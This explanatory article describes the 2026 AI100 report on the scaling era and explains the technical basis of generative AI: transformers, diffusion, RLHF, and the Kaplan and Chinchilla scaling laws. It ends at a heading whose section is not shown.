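# The AI100 2026 report on the scaling era and the rise of generative AI

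## The AI100 study and its 2026 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a programme at Stanford University. Every five years it asks a new group of experts how far artificial intelligence has come and how it is affecting society. It began in 2014 and published reports in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026. Generative AI systems learn patterns from examples and produce new text, images, sound, video or code. The report covers the five years in which they went from research previews to daily use by a good part of the world's population.

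### How the study works

The idea for AI100 came from Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term future. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) describes how the study's members split into three groups, which covered near-term opportunities and worries, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical problems. According to AI100, the questions were too big for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a century of studies. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* reports that he approached John Hennessy, a fellow computer scientist who was then Stanford's president, and that Hennessy liked the idea.

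A Standing Committee runs the programme from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its rotating membership includes people from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields. Barbara Grosz of Harvard was the first chair, and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto is the current chair. The committee frames the questions and recruits a Study Panel, which writes the report.

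Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first panel, which spent a year on *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, according to CRA's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Michael Littman of Brown University led the second panel, which had 17 authors, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *AI research takes a long view on perils and prospects*.

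Each new AI100 panel answers the same 12 standing questions, which makes the project a study over time rather than a series of separate reports. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) includes several of them: how much researchers have learned about the mysteries of human intelligence, what the prospects are for more general AI, how public feeling about AI has changed, and what governments should do. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, describes the new panel as measuring developments since 2021 against the previous panel's answers. The comparison therefore covers only two sets of answers so far, in a study meant to run for a hundred years.

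### The 2026 panel

The 2026 panel had 12 members, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who works on systems of many interacting AI programs, chaired it. The panel answered the 12 standing questions and added two "deep dives", one on geopolitics and one on scaling.

Three of its members work in Germany, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026). Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studies how people and machines behave together. Constantin also names Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Toby Walsh,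 an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney; and Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who works on making large models more efficient.

An eighth author may be Samantha Shorey, a design researcher in communication at the University of Texas at Austin. The Daily Texan's *UT professor to join Stanford panel on AI research* (2023) reported that the organisers picked her in September 2023. She won her place with an essay about the essential workers who oversee and troubleshoot AI systems, mostly without extra pay, and who are the most likely to lose their jobs once the systems improve. Moody College of Communication's *UT Austin assistant professor appointed to expert panel on artificial intelligence* quotes from the essay. Her selection does not establish that she was one of the twelve authors in 2026, but it does show that recruitment started at least three years before publication.

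### The twelve takeaways

The panel condensed its findings into 12 takeaways, four of which form its technical account of the period.

Takeaway 1 concerns scaling, which means improving AI systems by building them with ever more computing power and data. The panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021. It then argues that the approach is running into limits on both computing power and data, and that the leading edge is moving towards models that reason in steps and use more computation while answering. Constantin adds that new high-quality data is getting scarce, that compute for the most capable models costs too much, and that the panel expects more progress to come from smarter algorithms and smaller models. Few researchers would dispute that scaling drove the recent advances. The claim about limits is less settled, because it combines a diagnosis with a forecast.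 It is also milder than the headline over Constantin's article, since an approach can face constraints for years and still produce improvements.

In takeaway 2, the panel compares AI with the World Wide Web as a disruptive technology. It says AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had thought were out of its reach. The German press release, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), lists these three fields with journalism, music and retail as industries that technology has overturned in the past 30 years. In it, the panel also warns that other fields that feel immune may be next.

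Takeaway 3 is about science. The panel cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry as recognition that AI is changing research, and argues that AI is shortening research timescales while raising new grand challenges. According to the idw release, which is again more specific, work that used to take years now takes months or weeks.

In takeaway 12, the last of the four, the panel calls the speed of the past five years unprecedented and observes that few people foresaw where AI would be today. It expects the next five years to bring as many surprises if the pace holds. Takeaway 1 gives a reason why the pace might not hold, or might hold only by other means. The panel also writes that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it."

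The other eight takeaways cover the scale of investment in AI infrastructure (4), the concentration of leading-edge development among a few American and Chinese actors (5), cybersecurity (6), military AI (7), the fact that photographs and recordings can no longer be presumed trustworthy as evidence (8), the public's limited say in how companies build and deploy AI (9), risks once confined to science fiction (10), and fragmented governance (11).

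### What kind of evidence this is

An AI100 report is a review in which panel members assess other people's experiments, statistics and arguments without running new measurements. Takeaway 3 therefore mixes facts, testable claims and judgements. Anyone can look up the 2024 Nobel Prizes. Somebody could test the claim of "years to months or weeks" project by project, and its truth probably varies a great deal between branches of science. The statement that AI is "transforming" science is a judgement, and its weight depends on who makes it and what they have read.

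The case for trusting the verdict is that it comes from people who work in the field. In remarks published by Brown University (2021), Stone said AI100 reports differ from the many others about AI's impact because they are written by people who build AI systems or study their effects for a living, and because each report belongs to a series. These people can tell a solid result from a demonstration that will not generalise. Their judgement is also needed because some questions, such as whether AI is disrupting mathematics, can't be answered with a single number and require weighing different kinds of evidence.

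But insiders also share habits of mind, and some have a stake in the industry. Stone was both a professor and an executive director at Sony AI America when he made those remarks. Insiders can also misjudge where their field is going. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of Wooldridge's Stanford talk, said the talk would discuss why the field's experts had underestimated how far scaling would go. Joint authorship also means that readers cannot tell from a takeaway whether all twelve authors held it firmly or several merely tolerated it.

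The panel also takes political positions. Stanford HAI summarises a *Financial Times* piece of November 2026 in which the authors argue that society should treat the deployment of AI as a collective choice, not as something technology makes inevitable. They may be right, but technical expertise cannot settle the question.

The AI Index, which is easily confused with AI100, compiles data every year, whereas AI100 gives experts' assessments of what has changed. Stanford HAI publishes both, and the Index grew out of AI100 before becoming an independent project. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Walsh, a member of the 2026 AI100 panel, on the Index's steering committee. AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report Released* (2026) reports that the Index's ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, with nine chapters ranging from research and development to public opinion. In a typical entry,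 Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) records that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year.

The first headline finding of the 2026 Index is that AI capability is accelerating, with no plateau, while the first AI100 takeaway is that scaling is running into constraints. Both can be true because scaling is one way of improving capability, and the AI100 panel believes that other ways are taking over.

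### The basic vocabulary

Most of this argument rests on a handful of technical terms, and a very small example is enough to explain them.

A neural network is a calculation that turns numbers into other numbers using many adjustable values, called parameters. Suppose a network only has to guess whether "tea" or "soup" comes after the word "hot". It represents "hot" by the number 1, then multiplies that 1 by one parameter to get a score for "tea" and by a second to get a score for "soup". A fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the two. If both parameters start at 0, the scores are equal and the network gives each word a probability of 50%.

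The words here are tokens, the units of text that a language model takes in and produces. A common word is usually one token, and a rare or long word is split into several. A real model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, not two.

Training sets the network's parameters from examples. Say the first example is the phrase "hot tea". The loss measures how badly the network predicted, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. It would be 0 for a perfect prediction and very large for a confident wrong one. Calculus shows which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and by how much relative to the others. One step of a chosen size raises the "tea" parameter from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the "soup" parameter to −0.5. The network now gives "tea" a probability of 73%, and the loss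 on the same example is 0.31. A second step raises the probability to 82% and lowers the loss to 0.19.

Training on that one example forever would be a mistake. If "hot" is followed by "tea" three times out of four in the text at large and by "soup" once, the network's best prediction is 75% "tea" and 25% "soup", which gives an average loss of about 0.56. More training can't lower the loss further, because the network's only input is the word "hot", which doesn't determine the next word. Real language models have the same kind of floor, because some of what people write can't be predicted from what came before.

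Inference means running the trained network to get an answer. The parameters stay fixed while the network takes "hot" as input and computes the probabilities. To write a longer text, a language model picks a token, adds it to the text so far and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

Large networks do all this in layers. The outputs of one round of multiplications and additions become the inputs of the next, after a simple step such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without that step, more layers would add nothing, because successive rounds could always be reduced to a single one.

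Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes. As a rule of thumb, inference needs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training needs about six, because it also has to work backwards through the network to find the adjustments. For the toy network that is next to nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use, needs about two trillion operations for every token it writes, and training it on ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, which brings the figures down.)

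A trillion parameters is a realistic model size. Reported counts have stayed near that figure for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1* (2026), but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number for several of their most resource-intensive systems, so the apparent plateau may reflect secrecy as much as engineering. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, which has kept rising. Whatever constraints the AI100 panel has in mind, they had not stopped that growth by spring 2026.

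## What generative AI is and how it works

Generative AI produces new material of the same kind as its training examples. A classifier instead assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories, and a predictive system estimates a specific unknown, such as tomorrow's temperature. The most obvious difference is the number of possible outputs. An email classifier may have two, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token passages, and most requests have many acceptable answers among them.

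The difference between generating and classifying is smaller in how the systems work internally. *adaptNMT* (2024), which describes software for building translation systems, treats translation as a classification problem whose categories are the words of the vocabulary. On this view, a language model classifies each time it picks a token, and it generates text by repeating that step until the text is complete. Most systems pick each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same request can lead to different answers.

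A spam filter takes in a message and returns a label or a probability. It doesn't write emails, so it is clearly not generative AI. The term "generative" can still be confusing, because statisticians have long used it for any model of how the data themselves are distributed. A naive Bayes spam filter, which records how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, is generative in that sense. Someone could produce a crude spam message by drawing random words from its spam list, but nobody calls the filter generative AI.

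AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to classify, but it belongs with the predictive systems. It takes a sequence of amino acids and produces a set of three-dimensional coordinates, often for a protein whose structure nobody has measured. A loose definition of generative AI would include it, because this output is new, large and based on patterns in examples. However, its aim is to match the shape the protein takes in nature, so a different structure is normally an error, whereas a request for a poem about the sea has many acceptable answers. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, uses a generative method for the same purpose. AlphaFold 2's leading developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but for the AI100 panel's takeaway on science, the system is better evidence for AI in general than for generative AI.

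A coding assistant is generative, even though programs, like predicted protein structures, can be wrong. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and the assistant writes one. It can also do a classifier's job. When people ask whether a line of code contains a bug, it answers by generating a "yes" or a "no". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted a sample of requests to OpenAI's models by type. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% and classification 3.5%.

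### The transformer

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

The toy network lacked context because its only input was "hot". The word "tea" is much more likely than "soup" after "she drinks hot", but much less likely after "she eats hot". The network therefore needs information about the verb at the position where it makes its prediction, and attention carries that information there.

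First, software splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Each token's vector had 512 numbers, all learned during training. They added a second vector to each one that depends only on the token's position, because the attention formula contains no term for word order.

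Next, the network multiplies each token's vector by three different tables of parameters, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the second token influences the first. The value is the information that passes between them. With all the queries stacked as rows in a table Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the whole operation is

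softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The number of entries in each query is d. Softmax is the formula that turned the scores for "tea" and "soup" into probabilities.

Suppose the text is "she drinks hot" and each vector has four entries, so √d is 2. In this made-up example, the query for "hot" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

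| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| drinks | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| hot | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives roughly (2.2, 0.2). If the network uses these two numbers directly as its scores for "tea" and "soup", it gives "tea" a probability of 88%. If "eats" has the same key as "drinks" but the value (0, 3), the network gives "soup" a probability of 88% after "she eats hot". In a real model, training sets all the entries of the vectors, and they rarely have such clear meanings.

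Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, "drinks" would get 87% of the weight in this example, and the effect grows with longer vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 entries a typical value is around 8. Softmax applied to scores of 8 and 0 gives the first more than 99.9% of the weight. Small changes to the parameters then hardly alter the result, so training gets almost no signal about which way to move them. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why undivided dot products did worse, but the arithmetic supports their explanation.

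Softmax also makes the weights add up to 1, so giving one word more weight leaves less for the others. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) tried an alternative that sets each weight independently, on the reasoning that some tasks require full weight on several items at once.

"Hot" may draw on the earlier words "she" and "drinks", but no word may draw on the words after it. A mask enforces this by setting the scores for later words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. With the mask, the network can train on every position of a text at once, because no prediction can draw on the word being predicted.

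A transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, eight in the original, so that one can link a verb to its object while another links a pronoun to a name. It then passes each token's vector through a small ordinary neural network, and repeats both steps in each layer. A final multiplication and a softmax give a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. The original transformer used one stack of layers to process the source sentence and another to generate its translation. The GPT models keep only the second stack, which is enough to continue a text.

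Older translation systems used recurrent networks, which processed a sentence one word at a time, so a text of 1,000 words took 1,000 consecutive steps. During training, attention processes all the positions in a text at once, which suits graphics chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. The larger model of Vaswani and colleagues beat the best previous English-to-German results after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Its training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a two-millionth of what it takes to train a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens. But attention computes a score between each token and every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. The model also still writes one token at a time, because it needs each new token to compute the next.

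### Diffusion models

Most image generators of the past five years start with random noise and remove it bit by bit until a picture is left. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley proposed the idea in 2015, and a Berkeley group used it to produce high-quality images in 2020.

Training runs the process in the other direction, adding noise to a photograph at a randomly chosen level. For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the random noise is −0.5. They are mixed in the proportions 0.8 and 0.6, whose squares add up to 1 to keep the overall spread of values steady. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and estimates the noise. If its estimate for this pixel is −0.4, the loss is the squared error, 0.01. One pixel alone doesn't contain enough information to estimate the noise,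 but the network can use patterns across thousands of neighbouring pixels, such as the smoothness of most skies or the two eyes in most faces. By learning to separate noise from pictures, the network in effect learns what pictures look like.

To make a new image, the system starts with a frame of pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a fraction of it, and repeats, usually for dozens of steps. Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blurred average of many pictures, because pure noise is compatible with almost any picture. With small steps, a faint shape emerges by chance early on and limits what can follow, and the details settle later.

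Text steers the image through attention. A language network turns the caption into vectors, which the image network uses as keys and values, with queries that come from parts of the picture. Developers usually strengthen the caption's effect with a technique called guidance. During training, they hide the caption in some examples so that the network learns to work with and without one. During generation, the system makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference. If the estimate for a pixel is 0.2 without the caption and 0.5 with it, a guidance strength of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. Stronger guidance makes pictures match the caption more closely, but it reduces variety and, past a certain point, makes colours less natural.

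A transformer is a design for a network, while diffusion is a procedure for training a network and producing output with it. The two can work together, although people often list them as rival architectures of generative AI. Many newer image and video systems use a transformer to do the denoising in diffusion.

### From text predictor to assistant

A transformer that has only learned to continue text doesn't work well as an assistant. If a user asks it to explain the moon landing to a child, it may add three more requests of the same sort, because on the web such a sentence often appears in a list of exercises. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this problem to the training objective, since continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user wants.

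Instruction tuning continues to train the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it further using people's judgements of the model's own answers. Researchers had earlier developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied both methods to GPT-3, a 2020 language model with up to 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

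They hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. This first round of training used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that fits the rankings. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model puts the probability that a person prefers it at 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human involved, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changed the language model's parameters to raise the scores. Because the reward model only approximates human taste, training without some restraint tends to find high-scoring answers that read badly, so a penalty kept the language model from drifting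 too far from where it had started.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the source text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

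The raters judged how well an answer served the request, and GPT-3 often lost because its answers did not do what was asked. The result therefore does not show that the smaller model contained more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size. The extra training made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until the researchers mixed ordinary web text back in. The raters had also supplied the training data, which could have biased the result towards their own preferences. A separate group that had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, which removes much of that concern. But both groups were contractors for one company, and Ouyang and colleagues said that the method fits a model to the preferences of particular people, not to human values at large.

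The kind of examples also mattered. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a common baseline, while the models tuned on FLAN and T0 won 30% and 27%. Academic collections lean towards questions with short, checkable answers, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something for them.

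Later methods simplified the procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two of them. Direct preference optimisation (2023) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The other, from 2024, needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

### From pictures to video

Generative AI first reached the public through images. OpenAI's DALL·E, in January 2021, was a transformer that took a caption and continued it with a sequence of image tokens, which formed the picture. DALL·E 2 followed in April 2022, using diffusion to produce far better pictures. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with its parameters free to download, so anyone with a good gaming computer could run it. ChatGPT appeared that November.

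From 2023 the separate lines of development began to merge. A transformer needs a sequence of vectors, and the attention formula works much the same wherever they come from. Developers cut an image into small squares, or a recording into short slices, turn each piece into a vector and put it in the same sequence as the words. GPT-4 accepted images alongside text in 2023, and GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in one network in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's image generation from diffusion back to producing pictures token by token, so neither method has permanently replaced the other.

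Video is harder because objects must stay the same from one frame to the next. OpenAI's Sora, previewed in February 2024, removed noise from blocks that extend through time as well as across the picture, and produced clips of up to a minute. Google's Veo 3 added matching sound in May 2025. A year later, according to *Dream machine* (2026), Nvidia had a model that generates 60 seconds of video in one go with 2.6 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as GPT-3.

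### Was ChatGPT's release the turning point?

ChatGPT's central place in the panel's story has to be inferred from how the panel and Stanford describe the period, because none of the 12 takeaways in Smith's list mentions it. Stanford HAI starts the period with a "research preview", which was OpenAI's own label for ChatGPT. In a statement quoted by Constantin, Wooldridge describes the change since 2021 in terms of use, saying that general-purpose tools went from speculation to "an everyday reality". If the story is about AI becoming mainstream, the obvious candidate for its turning point is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

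The release was a modest technical step, though. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a retrospective by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes a low-key web page with a single input box, running on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had finished training that family of models early in 2022. The transformer was five years old, and GPT-3 was two. Ouyang and colleagues had published their method in March, and OpenAI was already selling access to InstructGPT models. The company used much the same method for ChatGPT, adding conversations to the training data.

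ChatGPT changed who could use the technology and how. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks, but it needed careful prompting, and most of its users were developers. ChatGPT was free and needed no programming. Conversation also made its mistakes easier to correct, since a user who got a poor answer could say what was wrong with it. Chat had made up only 8.4% of the OpenAI customer requests in Ouyang and colleagues' sample, which gave little sign of how popular the format would be. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

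Anthropic and Google released their own chatbots, Claude and Bard, within four months of ChatGPT's release. That was too little time to invent the underlying technology, but both companies already had large language models. ChatGPT's release had shown them how many people wanted a chatbot.

So the date marks the start of mass use better than it marks the start of the technology. The transformer and GPT-3 already existed when the previous AI100 panel published its report in September 2021. The panel did not yet have evidence that tens of thousands of human-written answers and rankings could turn such a model into a useful assistant, or that models would keep improving so much as companies made them larger.

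## Why more data and computing power gave better models

In its first takeaway, the AI100 panel attributes the chief advances in generative AI to "ever more compute and ever more data", as quoted by Smith. The panel gives invention less credit than most histories of technology do. In its view, transformers and diffusion models became revolutionary only when companies combined them with massive amounts of data and compute.

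The history of transformers fits the claim quite well. In 2017 the transformer was a very good translation system. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens in 2020, and its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 14,000 times as many as the 2017 model's. It could answer questions, write passable articles and translate, though nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks.

Scale explains only part of the progress in diffusion models. Stable Diffusion, which came seven years after diffusion was first proposed, learned from about two billion captioned pictures, so the amount of data clearly mattered. But it also needed less compute because of a new technique, removing noise from a compressed version of the picture that has 48 times fewer numbers than the picture itself. That is a large part of why it could run on a gaming computer.

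To separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods, researchers need to know how much a given amount of extra compute or data improves a model when the method stays the same. They can't separate the two effects using dates alone.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When data was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N roughly as

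L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a billion parameters, 2.25 for two billion and 2.14 for four billion. The researchers found similar laws for data and compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050 respectively.

The network's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

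These exponents are small, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The result was still very valuable to companies because the trends were regular, and some held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A company could train a series of cheap models, extend the trend line, and know roughly what loss an expensive model would reach before paying for it.

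The line can't continue forever. The formula sets no minimum loss above zero, so for a large enough model it predicts a loss close to zero, which is impossible for human text. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data.

According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, although researchers have found the same kind of curve for images, video and mathematics. One plausible explanation is that some patterns occur much more often than others. For example, "hot" often comes before "tea" but hardly ever before "rivet". Models learn the common patterns first. Each tenfold increase in data then supplies enough examples of a rarer batch, which lowers the average loss by less than the previous batch did. More parameters give the network room to store these extra patterns. If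 pattern frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the loss can follow one too.

### The Chinchilla correction

A company with ten times more compute can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do some of both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their own exponents, because the loss falls faster with data than with size. Model size needs the larger increase because the formula has to limit the loss from both a small model and too little data, and the loss from a small model shrinks more slowly.

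Developers largely followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for the amount of compute used to train them. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and amount of training text in three ways. The first method trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size. At each level, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models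 lacked capacity and larger ones saw too little text. The third fitted a single formula to all the results.

All three methods led to nearly the same advice, to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. With the first method, the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50, compared with 0.73 in the earlier work.

Much of the disagreement came from the schedule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Developers usually make large adjustments at first and smaller ones towards the end, and the small ones bring the loss down further. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length, so the loss measured partway through a long run was higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. This made small amounts of data look less effective than they were, which biased the advice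 for large budgets towards bigger models. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect model of the text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of data. Training compute is about 6ND, so for a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D.

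The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give these predictions for Gopher and for Chinchilla, the model that the team trained to test its theory:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
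| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited data added nearly five times as much to its predicted loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its larger training set lowered it by 0.09. The slight difference in compute explains little of the improvement, since a Gopher trained on 350 billion tokens would match Chinchilla's compute and still have a predicted loss of 1.98.

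The constants turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage is about half what it was with the original constants.

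One cause was that the published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which at 100 billion tokens inflates the data term by about 13%. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The early stop made the results look far more precise than they were. One exponent had a reported range of 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact reading of the chart and found that the range should be more than forty times wider.

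The correction strengthens the main finding. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, which disagrees with the team's other two methods and with the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20. In the corrected formula, Chinchilla's limited size and limited data also add almost the same amount to its loss, 0.08 each, as they should in a well-balanced model.

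Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer billions of requests also has to pay for inference, which is cheaper with a smaller model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 1,900 per parameter. One later study that Besiroglu and colleagues cite found that higher-quality text lowers the ideal ratio.

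### Lower loss, better abilities and usefulness

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but users care about how well the model does tasks. When loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.6% to 14.4%. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher averaged 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of harder tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

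This small change in loss can matter a lot because the loss is an average over all tokens. Many tokens are easy for any decent model to predict, such as the "of" in "because of the rain", and many others are impossible to guess. In "the capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word takes much knowledge of geography to predict. A model can get far better at predicting such words while its average loss barely falls.

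The gains were uneven, though. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The two models scored the same on a test of physical common sense, and their outputs were about equally toxic. The formula did not predict these results. The comparison was also imperfect, because Chinchilla used a newer training algorithm and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

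A model's usefulness depends on more than its ability, as the contractors showed when they preferred the small InstructGPT to GPT-3. A model that can do a task may also be too unreliable, slow or expensive for anyone to want it. The AI100 panel accepts this distinction: it credits scaling with the main advances but also writes, as Constantin reports, that "AI is not yet paying its way".

### How fast training compute has grown

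Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the compute used to train the most capable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Later models kept to that pace. Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 1,600 times the total for GPT-3, released five years earlier, which works out to 4.4-fold growth a year. The Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate, and much of the compute went into reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't describe.

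The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to the United Nations University (UNU), and equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the entire stock could repeat Grok 4's training in less than a day. Even the largest training runs therefore use a small part of the world's AI compute, leaving the rest for inference, experiments and other models.

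### Scale or better algorithms?

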